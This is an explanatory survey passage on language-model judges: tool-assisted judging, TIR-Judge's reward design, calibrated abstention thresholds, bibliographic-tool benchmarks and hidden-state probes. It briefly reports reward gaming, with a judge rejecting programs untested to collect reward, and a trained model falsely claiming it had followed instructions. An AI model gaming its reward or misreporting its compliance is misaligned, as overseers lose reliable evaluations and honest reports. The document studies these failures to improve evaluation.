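The 18 cases show that a tool can't fix a judgment that depends on something the tool doesn't check. But all 30 cases came from chat and safety questions, so they don't show how the agent fails on code, mathematics or long factual answers. The researchers also looked only at failures, so the count doesn't show how often a tool corrected a wrong verdict.

### Results with stronger models

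Later work also found large gains in some tests and little or no benefit in others. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 900 programs written for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Five models and five human programmers wrote the programs, and both groups produced correct and incorrect ones, which makes style a less useful clue to correctness than in the APPS test. Some judges could run code, including tests they wrote themselves, in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

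The table compares two judges with and without the sandbox. The last two rows use a separate set of programs that are all faulty, so they show the true negative rate.

| Measure | Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | Qwen3.6-35B, sandbox | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no tools | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, easier problems | 66.4% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, harder problems | 64.6% | 65.3% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
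| Faulty programs rejected, fault found by standard tests | 86.9% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Faulty programs rejected, fault missed by standard tests | 87.6% | 67.4% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

Two-thirds of the olympiad programs are incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would be about 67% accurate. Qwen did no better than this without tools, and tools didn't lift it above this level on the harder problems. DeepSeek improved with tools at both difficulty levels. To benefit from running code, a judge has to find an input that makes the program fail, which is harder when the problem is advanced and the bug is subtle.

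Both judges also accepted more of the faulty programs when they could run code. This may partly correct a tendency to reject too many programs, since a judge that rejects nearly everything will score well on a set with no correct programs. But passing a few tests can also give a judge false reassurance, because a faulty program can pass many tests and still fail another.

Running code still gave the judges better evidence. When a faulty program had passed the standard tests, Qwen found an input that exposed the fault 31.5% of the time with the sandbox and 10.9% without it. Deng and colleagues then trained the model to find such inputs, which raised its accuracy on the harder olympiad problems from 65.3% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.4% on those problems without running any code, so using a stronger model can provide some of the same benefit as tools. The researchers didn't test Opus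 with the sandbox.

Search has had mixed results as well. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), looking up evidence raised some small judge models' accuracy by as much as 44 points on one set of factual questions. But when GPT-4o checked claims about US court decisions for *CaseFacts* (2026), web search lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 57.4%. The search sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim. Finding the right precedent still takes legal expertise, even with a search tool.

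In a comparison by You and colleagues, judges that use tools or divide the work among several models had no general advantage. On JudgeBench, four of the five such systems scored between 45% and 52%, while three judges that only reason scored between 65% and 68%. The fifth, TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained to write and run code, scored 66.7%. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Finding outside evidence also helps little on JudgeBench, because a capable model can solve many of its problems by reasoning.

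Tools work best when they directly measure what the judge has to decide. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026), software could check every requirement, such as a limit on a computed score. Judges with access to that software mostly reached the same verdicts as a fixed checking program, but they made more tool calls than the program needed. For requirements like these, a developer could use the program instead of a judge.

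## TIR-Judge: training a judge to write and run code

Findeis and colleagues gave tools to judge models that had no special training in using them. TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues developed at Google in October 2025, is a small model trained to use its tool through reinforcement learning. (TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning.) It learns when to write a Python program, what to test and how to interpret the output. The training raised accuracy by about ten points on a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests, while giving the untrained model the same tool had added almost nothing. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involve computing or counting, and very little from questions that need specialist knowledge.

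### Alternating between reasoning and code

The judge receives a prompt x with the user's request and one or more answers, but no reference answer. At step k it writes some reasoning $r_k$ and a program $c_k$. A Python interpreter I runs the program and returns the output $o_k$, and all three join the record of the judgment so far:

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

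Here J is the judge, $s_k$ is the record after step k, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. The cycle repeats until the judge gives its verdict, so the judge can follow up a surprising output with a second program. If a program fails, the judge receives only the last line of the error message, which keeps the record short.

In one test, the user asked for a letter to a friend who had moved away, all in capitals and with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Answer A met both requirements. Answer B had enough Os but included some lower-case text, such as the word "remember".

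Qwen3-8B, the model that TIR-Judge started from, counted the Os by reading the answers. It reported 23 in A and 20 in B, although its own line-by-line counts for A add up to 26. It then concluded that B had more Os, overlooked the lower-case text in B, and chose B. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted the Os and compared each answer with an all-capitals copy of itself. The program found 58 Os in A and 60 in B, and showed that only A was fully in capitals, so the judge chose A. Language models are bad at this kind of counting because they process text in tokens, which often contain several letters, whereas a program can do each check in one line.

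### Rewarding correct verdicts and working code

After each practice judgment, the training program calculates a reward:

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 if the judge used at most three programs and they all ran without errors. $R_f$ is 1 if the judge followed the required format. On safety and general chat requests, $R_f$ also requires that the judge ran no code, which discourages pointless programs. The term $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise.

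| Judgment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, working code | 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) | 1 |
| Correct verdict, failing code | 1 × (0.1 + 0) | 0.1 |
| Correct verdict on a safety request, but with code | 1 × (0.1 + 0) | 0.1 |
| Wrong verdict, working code | 0 × (0.1 + 0.9) | 0 |

As with RM-R1, the judge makes several attempts at each item, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two of four attempts earn 1, one earns 0.1 for a correct verdict with failing code, and one earns 0 for a wrong verdict. The average is 0.525, so training discourages the attempt with failing code almost as strongly as the wrong verdict. If the other three attempts had all been wrong, the average would be only 0.025, and training would reinforce the attempt with failing code. Training therefore reinforces any correct verdict on items the judge usually gets wrong, and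 pushes it towards working code when most of its attempts are correct.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the judge's code tested anything relevant, and a judge that guesses correctly without running code can earn the full reward of 1. This could teach a judge to stop using its tool. Deng and colleagues saw this happen in a trial run that rewarded only the verdict on a program. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per judgment to below one, and accuracy on held-out programs stayed between 56% and 58% even as the training reward rose. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. The researchers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the judge supplied an input that exposed the fault. TIR-Judge was probably less prone to this problem, since always giving the same verdict earns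 little when the judge has to pick the better of two answers.

Multiplying by $R_c$ prevents the opposite problem. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to search Wikipedia and collections of research papers. When they rewarded a suitable choice of tool even if the verdict was wrong, the judge searched far more than necessary. When they gave no reward for tool use, it avoided searching and answered from memory. Their final version, like TIR-Judge, rewards tool use only when the verdict is correct.

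### Training data and two ways to start

The training set has 26,361 items. The judge scores answers separately in 12,450 of them, compares two answers in another 12,450, and picks the best of several in the remaining 1,461. Mathematics, code and general reasoning make up about 18,000 items. Another 3,263 involve instructions that a program can check, and the remaining 5,000 cover helpfulness and safety.

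People labeled some of the items. For many of the others, open models wrote the answers, and Xu and colleagues used a known solution or a checking program to determine which were right. They also removed training prompts that shared a run of eight words with a test set.

An untrained model writes poor tests, so reinforcement learning alone has little good behaviour to build on. The researchers tried two ways around this:

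- **TIR-Judge-Distill** first imitates a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged training items with a code interpreter, and the researchers kept about 10,000 of its correct judgments as examples. Reinforcement learning followed.
- **TIR-Judge-Zero** has no teacher. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the judge makes four attempts at each item. The researchers keep at most one attempt per item, which must be correct and free of code errors, and they favour short attempts with few tool calls. The original model learns to imitate these and then goes through reinforcement learning again. The whole cycle can then repeat.

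Zero, the version trained without a teacher, scored higher than Distill on the main tests, with 75.7% against 73.0% at 8 billion parameters and 76.3% against 71.3% at 4 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter Zero judge also had more reinforcement learning, with 23 hours on eight H100 processors compared with 8.5 hours for Distill, so the result doesn't show that imitating a teacher is harmful. Training cost about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill, including the fees for Gemini.

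### Results on the PPE correctness tests

The main results come from the correctness part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which is built from five existing benchmarks. In the pairwise version, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect answer in only one order, so the scores don't penalise position bias. The last column gives the results for RRM-32B, a larger judge trained to reason in text only.

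| Test | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B, untrained with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RRM-32B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 60.2% |
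| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 75.3% |

Running code helped the untrained judge in mathematics but slightly worsened its results on programs and exam questions. The harm was greater when Qwen3-8B scored each answer separately, and its average fell from 61.1% to 56.7%. Stronger models may need less training. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code, it improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on the pairwise tests but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues attribute such drops to a limit on tool calls, which Gemini sometimes reached without giving a verdict.

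TIR-Judge averages slightly higher than RRM-32B, a judge four times its size, but only because of the instruction-following test. On the other four tests, TIR-Judge averages 74.5% and RRM-32B 79.0%. RRM-32B scores higher even on short programs, where running code should help most.

The instruction-following result may also overstate TIR-Judge's ability, because its training included similar requirements about wording and structure. Accuracy rose by 22.4 points on IFEval. The gain was smaller but still useful on IFBench, where the instructions are less familiar and many of the requirements can't be checked by a program. Accuracy there rose by 7.6 points, from 61.3% to 68.9%.

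The researchers also used the judge to pick the best of 16 attempts at competition mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US contest, Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 with a single attempt, 4 by taking its most common answer, and 13 when the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge compared the attempts in a knockout tournament. Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on solved 24, 26 and 25 respectively, so the judge was no better than taking the most common answer. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges add less when the generator is strong.

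### How much of the gain comes from running code

The ten-point rise reflects both practice at judging and the use of code. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. Running code therefore improves accuracy beyond what training alone achieves, mainly on tasks with something to compute.

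Other text-only judges give a rough idea of how this varies by subject. On the mathematics pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 80.2% and TIR-Judge 94.0%. The 7-billion-parameter versions of RRM and RM-R1 covered most of that gap, scoring 88.0% and 91.2%, so much of the improvement in mathematics is evidently possible without code. On checkable instructions, none of the judges trained to reason only in text scored above 67.3%, even at 70 billion parameters, while TIR-Judge reached 80.8%. These judges started from different models and used different training data, but the contrast is large, and the obvious explanation is that a long chain of reasoning doesn't make counting letters much easier.

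TIR-Judge also started from a lower baseline than it had to, because it builds on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. Jayarao and colleagues gained 19 points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by turning thinking on in a smaller Qwen3 model, so an untrained judge with thinking on might have closed part of the gap.

The judge more likely improved by choosing better tests and reasoning better about the results than by writing fewer broken programs. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% for the untrained judge with code to 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero. Even if every error eliminated had caused a wrong verdict, that would account for less than four points, a small part of the gain.

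### Whether code can supply missing knowledge

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score only from 57.3% to 58.5%, and the Distill version fell to 53.8%. RRM-32B scored 68.4%, which may be partly because a larger model knows more science. But the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 also beat TIR-Judge, with 62.6%, so longer reasoning in text probably helps on these questions too.

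The apparent exception is the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, which rose from 35.0% to 61.7%. Its starting score was far below chance, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable verdict or consistently favoured the wrong answers. Correcting either fault would raise the score without adding any knowledge of science.

RewardBench 2 shows the same limit more clearly. Its factuality section has 475 questions, according to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). The table compares the 8-billion-parameter judge with Claude Opus 4, which was the top model on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

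| Category | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Precise instructions | 45.6% | 41.9% |
| Relevance to the question | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| Safety | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Factuality | 64.8% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.4% | 76.5% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their judge achieved 96% of Opus's average score. That is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the average obscures an 18-point deficit on facts. TIR-Judge's lead in mathematics would be little help to a developer who needed a judge for factual answers.

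A program can work out what follows from facts the judge already has, but it can't check the facts themselves unless it has access to a source. Suppose the question is how much of a 10-gram sample of iodine-131 remains after 24 days. The half-life is about 8 days, so the sample halves three times:

$$10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24/8} = 1.25 \text{ grams}$$

If a judge has the correct half-life, it can use code to avoid arithmetic errors. If it uses 12 days by mistake, the program will still run without errors and return 2.5 grams, and the judge may reject a correct answer with more confidence than it would have without code. In training, such a program would still count as clean code.

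### Later judges and specialist knowledge

Two judges from 2026 kept Python as the tool and improved other parts of the design. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, a 4-billion-parameter system that first writes a rubric from the user's request without seeing any answers. Its judge then decides how to check each criterion. It should run code for "mechanical" criteria, such as a word limit, which a program can check from the answer's text alone, and it judges "semantic" criteria, such as relevance, by reading. The score puts mandatory requirements first, so an answer that meets three of them always beats one that meets two, however well written the second is.

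ReVeR was more accurate on average than 8-billion-parameter judges that compare answers using rubrics, most clearly on instruction following. This extends TIR-Judge's strength but doesn't supply facts the judge lacks. For example, whether a drug dose is right would count as a semantic question, so the judge would have to rely on what it learned in training.

Liu and Wang also used several judges to train other models by reinforcement learning, and found that an accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a good model. When they used the most accurate of the judges that compare answers, the trained model's responses included claims that it had followed its instructions, but its IFEval score fell.

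*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on mathematics. Its verifier checks a solution from the first step to the last, then works back from the final answer to see whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. Given 128 attempts at each problem in the MATH500 set, the 4-billion-parameter verifier picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a Qwen3 model of the same size with thinking on. A version without tools did substantially better than the untrained model, and adding code improved the results further. The full procedure made only 1.6 tool calls on average but took almost three times as long as a single check.

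The same verifier also did much better than the original Qwen3-4B outside mathematics, scoring 66.0% against 40.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the training, the two-way checking and the tools, so it isn't evidence that running code supplied the missing facts.

For specialist knowledge, the more direct approach is to replace the interpreter with a search tool, which is also the remedy in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a medical judge, Med-TIV, to search medical textbooks and research abstracts in PubMed. Its reward is similar to TIR-Judge's, and it gets no credit unless its verdict is correct. The table shows how often two models correctly answered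 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when the judge helped select their answers.

| Model answering | Single attempt | With trained judge, no search | With trained judge and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 69.60% | 70.54% |
| AlphaMed-7B (a medical model) | 71.01% | 76.12% | 77.14% |

Search added only about one point for each model, or 12 and 13 of the 1,273 questions. Some of the larger gain in the middle column may not require a judge, because taking Qwen's most common answer to each question raised its accuracy to 66.38%. The table also gives accuracy for the final answers, not the judge's verdicts, so it could understate an improvement in judging. For instance, if most attempts at a question are wrong in the same way, a judge may catch several of them without changing the final answer. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may lack recent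 findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines, which are the topics a small model would most need to look up.

OpenReward reported a much larger benefit from search. On pairs of long answers about general, scientific and medical topics, the trained judge with search chose the better answer 91.3% of the time. A version of RM-R1 without search, which Hu and colleagues trained further on the same 27,000 training pairs, scored 68.0%. On the medical pairs alone, the figures were 91.0% and 65.0%.

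The labels make this result hard to interpret. A model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one it wrote with access to a source document counted as better, though no expert confirmed that it was. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools agreed with these labels only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o only 44%. Capable models that only lacked the facts should score close to 50%, so something about the answers labelled worse must have led them to prefer those answers. OpenReward may have learned to find and check the relevant evidence, to recognise the style of an answer based on a document, or both. Its advantage disappeared on RewardBench, where it scored 77.7% and the text-only RRM-7B scored 78.5%, although few of those questions require looking anything up.

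## Judges that look up evidence or decline to decide

Searching takes time and money and sometimes misleads a judge, so it makes sense to search only when the judge needs help. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Sher Badshah and colleagues, describes a judge that first tries to reach a verdict without searching. It searches the web if it is uncertain, and gives no verdict if it is still uncertain afterwards. The researchers use labelled cases to decide how much uncertainty to accept, aiming to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a limit the user sets. *SAGE* (2025), an earlier judge from the same group, searched the web for every case and had no such limit.

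### Measuring the judge's uncertainty

The judge reads a question and an answer, writes "True" or "False", and then gives a short explanation. Just before it writes the verdict, the model has a probability for each of the two words. If p is the probability of "True", the uncertainty U is the entropy:

$$U = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

U is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when the two words are equally likely. A probability of 0.98 for one word gives a U of 0.10, and 0.70 gives 0.61. Calculating U takes almost no extra computation but requires access to the model's probabilities.

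If the uncertainty U is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge decide again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

A judge can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. In one example, the question was which North African country's flag was plain green, and the proposed answer was Chad. Without search, the judge accepted this answer, falsely stating that Chad's flag is a solid green rectangle. With search results about Libya's former flag, it rejected the answer.

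### Setting a threshold

To choose a threshold, the user needs cases with known labels. Suppose the user will accept at most 10% wrong verdicts and has 500 labelled cases. Suppose also that the judge can't search, so there is only one threshold to set.

| Highest uncertainty accepted | Verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
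| 0.2 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% |

The last column is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For w wrong verdicts out of m accepted, it is the highest true error rate R at which w or fewer mistakes would still occur with probability δ, here 5%:

$$\Pr(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w) = \delta$$

The user should choose 0.2, which would let the judge decide 40% of the cases. The observed error rate at 0.3 is also below 10%, but it could be that low by luck. Under the bound, even a judge that makes no mistakes needs 29 labeled, accepted verdicts to meet a 10% limit, and 59 to meet a 5% limit.

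### The guarantee and its assumptions

If R is the true error rate among accepted verdicts and α is the user's limit, the guarantee is:

$$\Pr(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ at 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration sets would lead to an error rate within the limit. The guarantee covers the average over accepted verdicts, so it doesn't apply to individual verdicts or particular types of question. It also assumes that labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same source, with the same judge and generator, and that search results stay about as useful.

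The way the user searches for a threshold also matters. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed an earlier guarantee for pairwise judging. They test thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can then be accepted only if the first bad one passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

Pairs of thresholds have no such natural order. Badshah and colleagues test every pair and keep the one that decides the most cases, which favours pairs that did well on the calibration set by chance. The formal guarantee therefore needs a much stricter test for each pair. With a 20% limit and Qwen3-8B as the judge, the stricter test cut the share of cases decided from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share fell only from 100%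 to 93%. The main results use thresholds chosen without the stricter test, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to them. The researchers argue, reasonably, that the test is far too strict because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases.

### Error rates, decided cases and searches

The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set thresholds and the other to test them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B judging answers by Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 splits.

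| Dataset | Decided without search, 20% limit | Decided with search, 20% limit | Error rate with search, 20% limit | Decided with search, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87% | 100% | 14% | 78% |
| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 12% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 86% | 18% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | 14% | 81% | 18% | 5% |

Average error stayed within the limit for every judge and dataset. But the guarantee is about how often a single calibration succeeds, which an average doesn't show. Jung and colleagues did count the successes. On chat comparisons, their method met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91.0% of 1,000 runs, just above the promised 90%. Using GPT-4's confidence without calibrating it met the target in 0.1% of runs.

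When the limit was lowered to 10%, the judge gave no verdict on 95% of the Natural Questions cases. It also decided a smaller share of cases when a stronger model generated the answers. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B and a 20% limit, the same judge decided 51% of the Natural Questions cases and 53% of the HotpotQA cases.

On TriviaQA at the 20% limit, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases without searching, so 1,000 cases would need about 550 searches and 550 second judgments. The smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9% this way and would need about 910 of each. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, most accepted verdicts depended on search. The procedure still takes far less work than checking a long answer claim by claim. It could probably use fewer searches, since Qwen3-14B could decide 87% of TriviaQA cases without them. But it chooses thresholds that decide the most cases, regardless of how many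 searches they require.

The researchers credit the retrieved evidence for the improvement, but much of it seems to come from the search prompt itself. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, Qwen3-8B decided 5% of cases alone and 74% with search. It decided 57% when given the search prompt with the space for results left empty. The empty space might make the judge more likely to reject answers, for example, which would help if many of them were wrong.

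Another weakness is that a 7-billion-parameter model produced the labels by deciding whether each answer matched the reference, so the guarantee limits only disagreement with that model. When the researchers used exact word matching instead, the share of Natural Questions items that Qwen3-14B decided at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero. In specialist work, experts would have to supply the labels.

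### When the questions change

Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 verdicts during calibration, 900 on general questions with a 5% error rate and 100 on specialist questions with a 40% error rate. It makes 85 mistakes, or 8.5%, which is within a 10% limit. If a hospital then uses it only for specialist questions, 40% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong. The 10% guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only to the mix of questions used in calibration.

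Badshah and colleagues state that a new task, generator or judge requires recalibration. They tested only a change in search results, repeating the searches on TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. Many pages had changed, but average error stayed within the limit. Jung and colleagues tested answers from models absent from the calibration data, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. Neither test changed the kind of question.

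Thresholds failed more often when the data changed more. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds for accepting model outputs on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, which some developers use as cheap judges. With a 10% limit, thresholds based on the highest option probability failed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests on changed data. A learned score that combined several signs of uncertainty failed in 3 to 5, but Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data doesn't cover.

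Unlabelled questions alone aren't enough to calibrate a judge's confidence in a specialist domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with two imaginary domains that look identical without labels. 25% of the answers are correct in one domain and 75% in the other. A judge has to report the same confidence in both, so its confidence must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

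A few labels from the new domain can improve a judge's confidence scores. Afrin and Shihab adjusted small judges' stated confidence using labels from one task, then tested them on another. One common adjustment, Platt scaling, made the confidence scores worse than the raw ones in 34% of 448 transfers. Using 16 labelled cases from the new task instead reduced this to 12%. Sixteen labels are too few to certify even a 10% error limit, so this method can't replace the guarantee.

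Judges may also be confidently wrong across a new domain. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every language model judge tested on prose without a reference answer scored near chance but remained confident. A confidence threshold can't separate good verdicts from bad ones if the judge is equally confident in both.

### How many cases are left for people

Some abstention is unavoidable when a judge's overall error rate μ is above the limit α. The judge does best if every case it declines would have been a mistake. Even then, Kotte shows that it must decline at least this share:

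$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Without search, Qwen3-14B was wrong on 39% of the Natural Questions cases. To keep its error rate on the cases it decided to 20%, it would have to decline at least 24% of all cases (0.19/0.80). It actually declined 86%, largely because its uncertainty measure was poor at identifying wrong verdicts. A better measure can reduce unnecessary declines. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to predict its own mistakes raised the share of HotpotQA cases decided at a 10% error limit from 4% to 44%.

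*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* says the declined cases are for human review, but the researchers didn't carry out that review. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) proposes clearing legal answers that get a perfect correctness score and a high relevance score, and having lawyers check the rest. This saves time only if the judge's high scores are reliable, and the Polish exam gives reason to doubt that for at least one judge.

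The cases that a judge declines and leaves to people are also the harder ones. In Jung and colleagues' test, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on declined cases, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. A single reviewer may therefore not be enough for declined cases.

### Bibliographic tools in SciTaste-Bench

A structured database can be a better source than web search when the judge needs particular facts. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 300 published papers, 50 each from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The models saw each paper's title and abstract and rated it from 0 to 100. They rated the papers without tools, with web search alone, with nine tools that query bibliographic databases, and with web search and the database tools together.

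The "taste" score that the models had to match is a weighted average of seven measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
| Journal prestige | 15.3% |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% |
| Difference in meaning from earlier work | 11.6% |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% |
| Break with earlier literature | 8.9% |

No expert judged the papers, whereas reviewers supplied the labels in *SoundnessBench*. Gao and colleagues used 998 quantum physics papers to weight each measure by how well it predicted citations or journal prestige. A sound paper with few citations in a minor journal would score badly, so the benchmark is closer to a measure of academic impact than of scientific quality.

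The table gives marks out of 100 based on how close the models' ratings were to this score.

| Model | No tools | Web search | Structured tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.1 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27.6 | 32.7 | 47.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.2 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
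| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 28.7 |

Nine of the ten models did better with structured tools than with web search or no tools. This is unsurprising, because the tools return citation counts, journal names and author details, and much of the score is based on these. On the three measures closest to originality (new concepts, difference from earlier work and break with the literature), the models' ratings barely correlated with the correct values, with or without tools.

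The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which rated papers about 20 points too low on average when it used structured tools. Its median error was 100% of the correct score. A rating of zero would produce that error, so the model may often have failed to give a usable rating. The researchers had already fixed a software conflict and rerun the test, and they attribute the result to the model itself.

Qwen 3.8 Max's ratings with structured tools had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the correct scores in physics but only 0.31 in medicine. Gao and colleagues suggest uneven training data as a cause. Since the weights come from physics papers, the score may also be less meaningful in other fields.

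### Overruling a majority only with evidence

Even with good evidence available, a judge can still ignore it. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, therefore limited when a judge could overrule the most common answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose among four candidate answers to each question. For questions with retrieved documents, the rule works as follows:

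1. Return the majority answer by default.
2. Return the judge's choice instead if it appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't.
3. If neither appears, return a new answer that a model has worked out separately, provided that this one does appear.

Arithmetic questions have no documents to quote, so the system returns an answer that was calculated and checked separately. If the calculation gives no usable result, the system returns the majority answer.

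| Method | GSM8K (500 arithmetic problems) | HotpotQA (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge decides freely | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% |

Compared with taking the majority answer, the unrestricted judge gave five more correct answers on GSM8K and one more on HotpotQA. The rule gave twelve more on GSM8K and six more on HotpotQA, but its leads of seven and five answers over the unrestricted judge could be due to chance.

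In a further test on 30 HotpotQA questions, the majority answer was right 6 times, the unrestricted judge 3 times and the rule 8 times. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but 30 questions are too few to show that such mistakes are rare.

The extra attempt at solving each problem may account for much of the improvement, although Zhang and colleagues credit it to limiting the judge's authority. That limit can't explain the arithmetic result, because the rule for arithmetic doesn't use the judge's choice. On the 30 questions, four of the eight replacements were also new answers rather than the judge's choices.

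An answer can also appear in a document without being correct. If the question is which city hosted the 2012 Olympics, the evidence may mention "Paris" as a losing bidder. The rule would accept "Paris" if the majority answer was "London, England" and the documents contained only "London". The rule also needs a short answer to quote, which much specialist work doesn't provide.

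## INSPECTOR: reading scores from a small model's hidden states

INSPECTOR takes a judge's verdict from the model's internal numbers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge wrote its verdicts, and only its uncertainty came from such numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, have a small model read an answer without writing anything. A simple classifier, called a probe, then predicts the answer's score from the model's hidden states. The probes sorted answers into high and low quality much more accurately than the same small models did in writing. But accuracy here means agreement with a larger model judge, DeepSeek-V3, whose scores the researchers didn't compare with the answer keys.

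### The semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis

Li and colleagues propose that judging an answer takes much less "semantic capacity" than writing one. A model writing a solution has to plan and keep track of a long argument, whereas a judge mainly has to notice inconsistencies and errors. A small model might therefore represent an answer's quality in its hidden states even if it can't write a sensible verdict.

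In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many inches of ladder two workers climbed, and the solution correctly reaches 11,880. When prompted to score the solution for factuality, Qwen3-1.7B gave it 2 out of 5, partly because the solution converted feet to inches separately for each worker. The probe on the same model's hidden states predicted a 5, the score DeepSeek-V3 had given.

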